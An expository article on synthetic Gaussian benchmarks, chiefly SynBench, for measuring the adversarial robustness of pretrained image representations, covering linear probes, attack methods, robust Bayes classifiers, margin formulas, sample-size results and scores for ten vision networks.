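# Synthetic generative benchmarks for the adversarial robustness of learned representations

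## What a synthetic robustness benchmark measures

A synthetic generative benchmark tests a machine-learning model on artificial data that the tester draws from a known probability distribution. Because the tester chose the distribution, they know the true class of every example and, in some cases, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach. Researchers use such benchmarks on pretrained neural networks, mostly image networks, to find out how much of an input's content the network's internal description preserves, and how well that description holds up when somebody alters the input slightly to cause a mistake.

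### Representations and linear probes

An image network takes in a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, and passes it through a series of layers. One of the last layers outputs a shorter list, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the representation of the image. A laboratory pretrains the network once on a very large collection of pictures, and other people reuse its representations for their own tasks, such as sorting X-rays or satellite photographs.

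Linear probing is the least computationally demanding way to reuse a network. The user freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its representations. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, this divides the space of representations with a flat boundary. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the probe as a way to study a network's layers, and reported that classes become steadily easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers. Probing has since become a standard way to evaluate pretrained networks. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, reports 88.4% accuracy for a linear probe on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

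### Adversarial perturbations and attacks

A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still have very poor robustness. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. Under the usual definition, given by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is any valid input within a distance limit ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class.

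"Distance" needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and two are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two can give very different sizes for the same change. A picture in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a change of about 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 1.7 in ℓ2, while altering one number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and its ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

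Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of a given strength. Three attacks recur in this literature:

- PGD (projected gradient descent), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted ε-ball.
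- The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, by minimising the size of the change together with a term that falls as the wrong class gains on the right one.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks that need no tuning (two improved versions of PGD and two of a different design) and credits the model only with the inputs that survive all of them.

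A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and published measurements have often been too high. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then developed attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, nearly all had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

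The best defended models come from adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 of them from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The 98 models in that category average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, so even networks built to resist attack lose about 34 percentage points of accuracy under it.

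### Margins in two spaces

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation strength ε that the tester picks. The margin of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so it does not depend on ε. The input is safe at strength ε exactly when its margin is larger than ε. A pretrained network with a linear classifier on top has two margins, one in the input space and one in the representation space.

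The input-space margin is the one that matters to someone defending against an attacker, who can touch only the picture. Computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks. The representation-space margin answers an easier question, namely how far the representation itself would have to move before the linear classifier changed its mind. The boundary there is flat, so the answer is a short formula. If the winning class has score fᵢ and weights wᵢ, and a rival has fⱼ and wⱼ, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary between them is

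(fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂,

and the margin is the smallest such distance over all rivals.

The input-space and representation-space margins are linked by how far a small change to the picture can push the representation. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a decision is safe whenever no permitted perturbation moves the representation by more than its representation-space margin. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) relies on a related bound. If a network never stretches a change by more than a factor L, its Lipschitz constant, then the input-space margin is at least the representation-space margin divided by L. A representation 6 units from the boundary, in a network with L = 30, guarantees a margin of 0.2 in the picture. With L = 3,000, the same 6 units guarantee only 0.002, so a wide representation-space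 margin is not evidence of robustness unless we also know how much the network stretches changes.

How far an attack can move a network's representations depends on the data. Nern and colleagues measured this for a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, using three other datasets. The average shift was 2.75 on landscape and city photographs, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On the last two, almost no test picture met the condition for guaranteed safety. Sensitivity measured on one kind of picture therefore need not carry over to another, which is a problem for testing networks on artificial inputs.

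*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared estimated input-space margins with the gap between the two highest class scores, a stand-in for the representation-space margin, across the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets. In all but two of the models, the two measures put the images in much the same order, with a rank correlation as high as 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). However, all the networks had been trained for robustness, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary pretrained networks, in which nearly every input lies close to the boundary.

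### The best possible classifier

Suppose a classifier has to tell two equally common classes apart using a single measurement. The measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for class A and on +1 for class B. The curves overlap, so a reading of 0.3 is more likely to come from B but could come from A. The best rule is to guess B above zero and A below it, which is right 84.1% of the time. More data or computing power can't improve on that, because the remaining 15.9% of cases lie on the wrong side of zero.

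This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier: for every input it picks the class that is most probable given that input, and its error rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest possible. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give the formula for two equally common bell-shaped classes of the same spread. In one dimension it reads

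Bayes error = 1 − Φ(distance between the centres / (2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Moving the centres out to −2 and +2 raises the best accuracy to 97.7%.

If an adversary can shift every reading by up to 0.5, a reading from B is sure to be classified correctly only if it started above 0.5, and the best achievable accuracy in the original example falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. Robustness therefore has an optimum, as accuracy does, and the classifier that attains it is called the robust Bayes classifier. In the symmetrical one-dimensional case, it uses the same cut at zero as the ordinary Bayes classifier, but in many dimensions the two can differ.

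Nobody can do this calculation for photographs, because it requires the full probability distribution of the pictures in each class. Estimating that distribution from examples is infeasible by brute force. Theisen and colleagues note that most such estimators need on the order of (1/r)^d examples at resolution r in d dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so at r = 0.1 they would need on the order of 10^3072 examples.

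### The case for a known optimum

When a linear probe does badly on a real dataset, the network may be poor, or the dataset may be biased, unrepresentative or simply hard. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?*, motivate SynBench with this problem. The benchmark uses pairs of high-dimensional Gaussian classes. Their example is two sizes of one image network, ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/16. The larger does better on 23 of 27 probing tasks in one well-known comparison, but other papers found that the smaller does better on food photos, X-rays and MRI scans, so the ranking depends on which datasets are chosen.

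A task with a known optimum removes part of this ambiguity. In an example from Ko and colleagues, the classes can be separated with 90% accuracy in the input space, but a classifier working on the representations reaches only 60%. Since the data allow 90% accuracy, the 30-point loss comes from the network.

"Lost" can mean that the network discarded the information that distinguished the classes, or that it kept the information in a form no linear boundary can use. Theisen and colleagues proved that an invertible transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged, so a network that scrambled its input reversibly would keep the full 90% in principle but could still fail a linear probe. The difference hardly matters to a user who intends to attach a linear classifier, but it might matter a lot to one who plans to retrain the whole network. Part of a gap can also come from training the probe on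 too few examples, which is a fault of the test procedure.

A harder objection is that a weakness on synthetic data may not matter for photographs. Ko and colleagues call their benchmark a "necessary" and "minimum" test, on the grounds that a network that degrades ideal data has a weakness that could surface elsewhere. The network certainly degrades those data, but whether this affects its performance on photographs is an empirical question. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly every way of setting them looks like television static. Researchers commonly assume that natural pictures lie on or near a much thinner, low-dimensional set, the data manifold. Moving along it might turn a face or change the lighting, while moving off it produces patterns that no camera would record. Gaussian noise added independently to every pixel spreads in all directions,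 including off the manifold. Training on photographs does not specifically teach a network to preserve differences between two clouds of such noise, so the network could fail the benchmark and still work well for its users.

Designers of benchmarks therefore have to choose what to give up. Real photographs are realistic, but people can mislabel them, and the best achievable accuracy is unknown. Gaussian classes have exact labels and a known optimum, but they don't look like real images. Software that draws a chair from a geometric model provides an exact label, but the optimum is still unknown. Theisen and colleagues tried to come closer to combining all three properties by training an invertible network to turn Gaussian noise into images and calculating the exact optimum for the images it produced. These images only approximate the originals, however. For CIFAR-10, their method put the lowest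 possible error at 2.46%, but existing classifiers had already reached 0.3% on the real images, so 2.46% cannot be the minimum for those.

### Checking a synthetic score against real results

Most of the evidence that a synthetic score means anything outside its own test takes the form of a correlation. The researcher scores several networks on the artificial data, measures the same networks on real tasks, and asks whether the two lists of numbers go together. Pearson's coefficient r measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line:

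r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks (best, second best and so on) in place of the values, so it asks only whether the two lists agree on the order. For somebody choosing between networks the order is usually what counts.

With few networks the two can tell quite different stories. Ko and colleagues report r = 0.92 between the SynBench score and average accuracy on 27 real tasks, over five networks:

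| Network | Synthetic score | Average real accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.02 | 72.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.58 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.59 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLRv2) | 0.81 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-101 (SimCLRv2) | 0.87 | 75.4 |

Spearman's coefficient for the same five pairs is only 0.36. ViT-B/32 is far below the other four networks on both measures and almost entirely determines the slope of the line. Without it, Pearson's r drops to 0.48. The other four are within 1.2 percentage points of one another in real accuracy, and the one with the highest real accuracy has the lowest synthetic score of the four.

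Ko and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their correlation, r. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.645/√(n − 3) for n networks, and converts back. With n = 5, the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.99, or from a modest correlation to a near-perfect one. Adding four networks changed r to 0.88 and the interval to 0.61–0.97. Spearman's coefficient for all nine is about 0.65. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the networks as independent draws, but several share an architecture or a training set.

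Averaging over 27 tasks also hides how much the correlation varies between datasets. Over the original five networks, it ranges from −0.64 on photographs of flowers to 0.96 on a dataset for identifying the country where a picture was taken. Ko and colleagues reply, reasonably, that no single score could track every dataset when the best network differs between datasets. But the average is of limited help to a user with one particular task in mind.

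## The two-Gaussian reference and its best robust classifier

The two Gaussian classes in SynBench have the same covariance, so there are formulas for the most robust classifier, its accuracy and its margins.

### The model and its ordinary optimum

Each example is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, x follows a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution,

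x | y ~ N(yμ, Σ).

The class centres lie at +μ and −μ, so μ is half the difference between them. If the centres are not symmetrical about zero, subtracting their midpoint from every x makes them so. Both classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which describes the shape of the clouds. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the numbers in x, and the other entries measure how pairs of those numbers vary together. When Σ = I, the identity matrix, the clouds are round and the numbers vary independently, each with variance 1.

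A linear classifier answers +1 if the weighted sum wᵀx is positive. For examples of class +1, this sum follows a bell curve with mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw. Class −1 is the mirror image, so the accuracy is

a = Φ( wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The weights w = Σ⁻¹μ maximise accuracy and give Fisher's linear discriminant. When Σ is diagonal, Fisher's rule divides each entry of μ by the variance of that coordinate, so it relies heavily on coordinates that vary little within a class. Its accuracy is Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). A curved boundary cannot improve on this, because the log ratio of the two class densities is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is linear in x.

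### The robust Bayes classifier

Now let an adversary add to each x any change of ℓ2 length up to ε. The most damaging change pushes x straight towards the boundary and moves the weighted sum by ε‖w‖₂. The robust accuracy of a linear classifier is therefore

Φ( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Maximising this over w gives the best linear classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that no curved boundary does better. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated the result and supplied lemmas that yield a short proof.

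Suppose the adversary doesn't look at individual examples, and simply shifts every example of class +1 by −z and every example of class −1 by +z, with ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε. The classifier then faces two ordinary Gaussian clouds centred on ±(μ − z), so its accuracy is at most Φ(√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))). An adversary who can tailor the change to each example is at least as strong, so this ceiling also applies to robust accuracy, for every classifier and every permitted z. The lowest ceiling comes from the z that minimises

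(μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε.

The Bayes-optimal classifier for the shifted clouds has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

and on the original problem it reaches the ceiling exactly. At the minimum, z has length ε and points in the same direction as w, since otherwise sliding z along the surface of the ε-ball would reduce the quantity further. Hence wᵀz = ε‖w‖₂, which means that the uniform shift is already the worst possible attack on this classifier. Putting that into the formula for robust accuracy gives Φ(√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))), the ceiling itself. All of this assumes ε < ‖μ‖₂. With a larger budget the adversary can choose z = μ, which puts one cloud on top of the other, and no classifier beats a coin toss.

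Because z and w are parallel, z = τw for some number τ ≥ 0. Substituting and solving gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

the form that appears in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). Without an adversary τ is zero and w is Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹μ. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, τ grows without limit, Σ becomes negligible beside τI, and w turns towards μ. The adversary's budget has the same effect on the weights as adding an equal amount of variance to every number. Numbers with little natural noise then lose the advantage that Fisher's rule gives them.

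### A worked example

If each example consists of two numbers, with μ = (1, 0.5) and Σ = diag(1, 0.25), the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the two numbers separate the classes equally well on their own. But an attacker must change the first number by 1 to move it from its class centre to zero, and the second by only 0.5.

Fisher's weights are (1, 2), which give an accuracy of Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% and a centre margin (the distance from a class centre to the boundary) of 2/√5 = 0.894. For τ = 1, the weights are (1/2, 0.5/1.25) = (0.5, 0.4). The vector z is the same, so ε, the length of z, is 0.64. The accuracy drops to 90.3% and the centre margin rises to 1.093.

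| Budget ε | Angle of w from the first axis | Accuracy (%) | Centre margin | Robust accuracy at ε (%) | Fisher's robust accuracy at ε (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63° | 92.1 | 0.894 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.32 | 51° | 91.6 | 1.015 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| 0.64 | 39° | 90.3 | 1.093 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| approaching 1.118 | 27° | 88.7 | 1.118 | 50.0 | 36.2 |

At ε = 0.64, the robust classifier loses 1.8 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 4.9 points of robust accuracy. The last row is the limit, where w points along μ and the centre margin equals ‖μ‖₂. *SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the benchmark, illustrates the same rotation of the boundary for a two-dimensional case.

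### The accuracy-margin curve

SynBench needs a reference for margins as well as for accuracy. With two classes, the ℓ2 margin is |wᵀx| / ‖w‖₂. This margin depends on how far apart the classes are, so Ko and colleagues divide it by the margin at the class centre, wᵀμ / ‖w‖₂. The length of w cancels, leaving a scaled margin of |wᵀx| / wᵀμ, which equals 1 for an example at its class centre.

They then average over the correctly classified examples. Write t = wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw), so that a = Φ(t) and t = Φ⁻¹(a). The signed quantity y·wᵀx / wᵀμ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/t, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. The average of a normal variable over its positive values is its mean plus its standard deviation times φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the standard normal density. This gives

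expected scaled margin = 1 + φ(t) / (a·t).

The second term is large when accuracy is barely above 50% and vanishes as accuracy nears 100%, so the curve falls from left to right. For Σ = I, t is simply ‖μ‖₂, and the values are:

| ‖μ‖₂ | Accuracy (%) | Expected scaled margin | Expected unscaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.0 | 8.35 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
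| 2 | 97.7 | 1.03 | 2.06 |

Ko and colleagues describe the falling curve as a robustness-accuracy trade-off and use it as the benchmark's reference. With identity covariance, however, choosing a classifier involves no such trade-off. The minimising z is then εμ/‖μ‖₂, so w = (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ, which points along μ whatever the budget. All the ε-robust classifiers therefore coincide, as Ko and colleagues note, so each task gives only one point on the curve. To get the other points, they change the task by setting every entry of μ to s/√d, so that ‖μ‖₂ = s, and varying s from 0.1 to 5, which raises the accuracy from about 54% to almost 100%.

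The curve therefore compares easy tasks with hard ones, and it falls because of the scaling. When ‖μ‖₂ drops from 2 to 0.1, the average margin shrinks from 2.06 to 0.84, but the divisor shrinks from 2 to 0.1. Even the 0.84 is mostly noise, because points from a single cloud centred on the boundary would lie 0.80 from it on average.

A real trade-off exists when Σ is not a multiple of the identity, and the formula still applies. In the worked example, moving from Fisher's classifier to the one for ε = 0.64 raises the average margin of correct points by 26%, from 0.995 to 1.253. The scaled margin rises by only 3%, from 1.113 to 1.146, because most of the gain is in the centre margin, which the scaling divides out. The scaled margin can also favour an inferior classifier. A classifier that used only the second number would have 84.1% accuracy and an average margin of 0.64, both worse than Fisher's,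 but a higher scaled margin of 1.29.

The formula depends only on the accuracy, so any two Gaussian tasks with equal accuracy have the same expected scaled margin, whatever their dimension, covariance or budget. This is awkward for SynBench-Score, which compares the area under a network's curve with the area under the reference curve. Ko and colleagues find a network's margins by modelling its representations as two Gaussians with a general covariance. If that model were exactly right, the scaled margin would add no information beyond the accuracy, and every network would lie on the reference curve at the point given by its accuracy. Vertical departures from the curve can come only from non-Gaussian representations or sampling error.

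### Other ways of measuring the perturbation

For an adversary limited in another norm, the only change to the derivation is that ε‖w‖₂ becomes ε times the dual norm of w, which for ℓ∞ perturbations is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The norm cancels in the scaled margin, so Ko and colleagues obtain the same curve for every ℓp norm. A benchmark based on that curve can't distinguish a task easy to defend in ℓ∞ from one impossible to defend.

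Two tasks with the same best standard error can have very different best robust errors. Dan and colleagues compare two tasks with Σ = I and ‖μ‖₂ = 6. In one, every entry of μ equals 6/√d, and in the other, the first entry is 6 and the rest are zero. Without an adversary, the best error rate in both is about one in a billion. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 6/√d can erase all of μ in the first task, which raises the error to 50%. In the second task, it can only reduce the single nonzero entry from 6 to 6 − 6/√d, which is a very small change when d is large.

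SynBench spreads the difference between the class means evenly across all the numbers in the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. Even at the widest separation, s = 5, shifting every number by s/√d, or about 0.013, makes the classes indistinguishable, though the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 1. An ℓ2 adversary would need a perturbation of norm 5 to do the same.

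Bhagoji and colleagues explain that one classifier can be optimal for every budget ε if the set of permitted perturbations has the same shape as the Gaussian clouds. Round clouds match an ℓ2 ball, so the best robust classifier is the same for every ε. When the shapes differ, the best classifier generally changes with ε. For round clouds and an ℓ∞ adversary, the optimal weights come from moving every entry of μ towards zero by ε and stopping at zero. Features whose entries are smaller than ε therefore get no weight, even though they are useful when there is no attack. SynBench is an exception because the entries of its μ are equal, so subtracting ε from all of them leaves the direction unchanged.

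### The optimum as a matching problem

The proof by Bhagoji and colleagues also covers data that are not Gaussian. If an example from one class is close enough to an example from the other that the adversary could turn both into the same input, any classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. When as much of one class as possible is paired with such partners in the other, half of the paired share is a lower bound on the error rate. Their first theorem uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best matching between two distributions, to show that some classifier attains this bound exactly. For two Gaussians, the best pairing shifts the distributions towards each other by z and matches the parts that overlap, which leads back to the linear classifier derived above.

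The theorem also gives a lower bound on adversarial loss for real images, calculated from 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks had a loss above this bound under a PGD attack, and the gap widened as the ℓ2 budget grew. Training failed to converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

This is a known optimum for real images, but it applies only to the 4,000 images in the calculation. On average, the lowest possible loss is lower on a finite sample than on the population, because a classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample. Part of the gap may therefore be impossible to close on new images.

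For general two-class distributions, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) show in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that a robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order ε or √ε of the Bayes boundary, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is.

### Unequal classes and a third class

Balance between the classes matters more than one might expect. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the optimal ℓ2-robust classifier for round clouds when a share π of the examples belongs to class +1. With variance 1 and ε < ‖μ‖₂, it answers +1 when

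xᵀμ(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) > q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

When the classes are balanced, q is zero and the best robust classifier does not depend on ε. When they are unbalanced, a larger ε moves the boundary further into the rarer class, and no single classifier is best for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

One of their illustrations has ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. With these values, the formula puts the boundary along μ at 0.69 for the ordinary Bayes classifier and at 1.39 for the robust one, which is past the centre of the rarer class at 1. Moving from the first to the second lowers ordinary accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. Always predicting the more common class would score 80% on both, which is better than the ordinary Bayes classifier does under attack.

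The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. An adversary in effect expands the region where the classifier errs, so replacing each error region with a half-space of equal probability never increases the error under attack. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, then shows that the two half-spaces can be combined into one linear classifier.

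With three classes in a row, the best robust classifier can change abruptly as the class proportions vary. In a one-dimensional example in which the middle class has 30% of the data and the outer classes 35% each, a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the Bayes classifier. Any region narrower than 2ε is useless under attack, since the adversary can push every point out of it. A slight change in the class proportions can therefore make the middle region disappear, or reappear with a width of at least 2ε. Dobriban and colleagues derived the best classifier among those with two parallel boundaries, but its optimality among all classifiers remained a conjecture except in special cases. A benchmark with two balanced classes avoids this difficulty.

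### Learning the classifier from examples

So far we have assumed that μ and Σ are known. The number of examples needed to learn them first drew attention to the Gaussian model in robustness research. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied spherical Gaussians with ‖μ‖₂ = √d and a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). They proved that with a single labelled example (x, y), the linear classifier w = yx has an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability. To get the same error against an ℓ∞ adversary with a fixed budget ε ≤ 1/4, it is enough to average yx over a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. When σ is at the upper end of its allowed range, no algorithm succeeds with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples.

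A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. The average of n examples estimates each entry of μ with an error of about σ/√n. On ordinary inputs these errors largely cancel. An ℓ∞ adversary shifts every coordinate toward misclassification, so the errors add up to a loss of roughly εdσ/√n, while the signal wᵀμ is about d. The signal exceeds this loss only if n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ is near d^(1/4).

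Schmidt and colleagues suggested that real networks face a similar shortage of data. In their experiment, an adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training pictures even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was about 50 points lower, at 47%. They also showed that the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. When every number in an example is −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each number to −1 or +1 before classifying removes that need.

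Bhagoji and colleagues computed the exact minimum error for a learner who knows that μ itself came from a Gaussian distribution, and thereby closed the logarithmic gap between the two bounds. Dan and colleagues dropped that assumption and allowed any unknown Σ. They estimate μ and Σ from n examples and put the estimates into the formula for w. The resulting robust error exceeds the optimum by an amount of order

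r · e^(−r²/8) · d/n, where r = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)).

They also proved that no method can do essentially better across all tasks with the same r.

Simple averaging, by contrast, can fall short of the best robust accuracy however much data there is. In one simulated task, each example has 50 numbers, Σ = I and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The first entry of μ is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1, so the adversary can erase the difference between the classes in every entry but the first. The best robust classifier uses only the first number and attains 84.1% robust accuracy. The averaging rule converges to weights proportional to μ, so it still uses the other 49 numbers, and its robust accuracy levels off at about 80%.

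The factor d/n also roughly indicates the estimation error in SynBench, because Ko and colleagues estimate the means and covariances in the representation space. For a 768-dimensional representation, d/n is 0.38 with 2,048 examples and 0.02 with 32,768.

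## Scoring ten pretrained image models against the Gaussian reference

SynBench tests a pretrained network on 50 classification tasks of graded difficulty, compares the results with the Gaussian reference, and summarizes the comparison in one score. The scores Ko and colleagues published for ten image networks range from 0.01 to 0.66. A score of 1 would mean that a network lost nothing the reference classifier could use.

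### From noise images to a score

The tasks correspond to s = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5, where s is the length of μ. At each level the program goes through five steps:

1. It draws training images and 2,048 test images from the two Gaussian classes.
2. It calculates the best possible accuracy, Φ(s), and the expected scaled margin, using the formula behind the reference curve.
3. It runs the images through the network and uses the training representations to estimate two class centres and one shared covariance matrix.
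4. It builds the robust Bayes classifier for the two fitted Gaussians, with a budget ε that the tester chooses.
5. It applies this classifier to the test representations and records the accuracy a and the average scaled margin b of the correctly classified ones.

For any threshold accuracy, SynBench then adds up b over the levels whose accuracy exceeds the threshold, and divides by 50. Plotting the result against the threshold gives the network's curve. The score is the area under that curve between a threshold of 0.7 and 1, divided by the same area for the reference. Doing the integral by hand gives a simpler expression:

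SynBench-Score = Σ b · max(a − 0.7, 0) / Σ b\* · max(a\* − 0.7, 0),

where both sums run over the 50 levels and the stars mark the reference values. Each level counts in proportion to its scaled margin and to how far its accuracy exceeds 70%. A level at 70% or below counts for nothing. From s = 2 upwards, which covers 31 of the 50 levels, b\* is within 3% of 1, so the reference total is mostly a matter of accuracy.

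The images look like television static. Every entry of μ is the same, so the classes differ only in average brightness, by about 0.026 at the easiest level. This difference is too small to see, but averaging 150,528 numbers reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.0026, and the best classifier compares the average with the midpoint between the class means. With identity covariance, SynBench therefore tests how precisely a linear classifier can recover the overall brightness of static from a representation. There is no obvious reason why training a network to recognise objects such as dogs and lorries would preserve that information.

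The method needs no attack and no real images, which keeps computing time moderate. On one GeForce RTX 2080 Super graphics card, drawing 2,048 images for one level takes 59 seconds, and scoring them takes 37 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 81 for ViT-L/16. All 50 levels therefore take about 80 minutes for ViT-B/16 and just under two hours for ViT-L/16. On the same card, AutoAttack took 20 hours and 92 hours to test these networks on 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures. PGD took only 21 and 77 minutes, less than a full SynBench run.

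Ko and colleagues also claim that their method is 50 times faster than older measures of representation quality, which took 6,807 seconds for ViT-B/16 on a different card. This is roughly right for a single difficulty level, but computing a full score takes about 4,800 seconds.

### The ten scores

Eight of the networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches. Ti, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The other two are ResNets, an older convolutional design. DINO and SimCLRv2 are methods of pretraining without labels, and the four networks without either term in their names were pretrained on labelled images. The last two columns below come from a separate test, in which Ko and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gaussian images and attacked it with PGD at an ℓ2 strength of 0.2.

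| Network | Score | Score if the threshold starts at 0.85 | Probe accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.01 | 0 | 76.0 | 50.8 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.20 | 0.01 | 92.1 | 51.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 96.1 | 52.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 96.4 | 52.9 |
| ViT-S/8-DINO | 0.40 | 0.16 | 95.8 | 51.1 |
| ViT-S/16-DINO | 0.48 | 0.25 | 97.9 | 55.5 |
| ViT-B/8-DINO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 98.8 | 49.6 |
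| ViT-B/16-DINO | 0.55 | 0.38 | 99.3 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-101 (SimCLRv2) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 99.4 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLRv2) | 0.66 | 0 | 99.8 | 50.1 |

All six networks pretrained without labels score higher than all four pretrained with labels. Ko and colleagues connect this with theoretical work on what pretraining without labels favours. But the two groups were also trained on different image datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

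The cleanest comparison is between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/16-in21k. Both were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 was then trained further on the standard 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 has the higher score, and in the 2022 preprint Ko and colleagues found that it also has higher linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.0% against 89.6%) and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with blur, noise and other corruptions (81.2% against 71.4%).

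ViT-B/32 is a counterexample in the same preprint. It uses larger patches and scores 0, yet its probe accuracies of 92.2% and 76.6% are both higher than those of ViT-B/16-in21k, which scores 0.20.

Ko and colleagues later scored a few more networks. Three versions of Swin, another transformer design, scored 0.21, 0.25 and 0.27, in the same order as their ImageNet accuracies of 84.5%, 86.4% and 87.3%.

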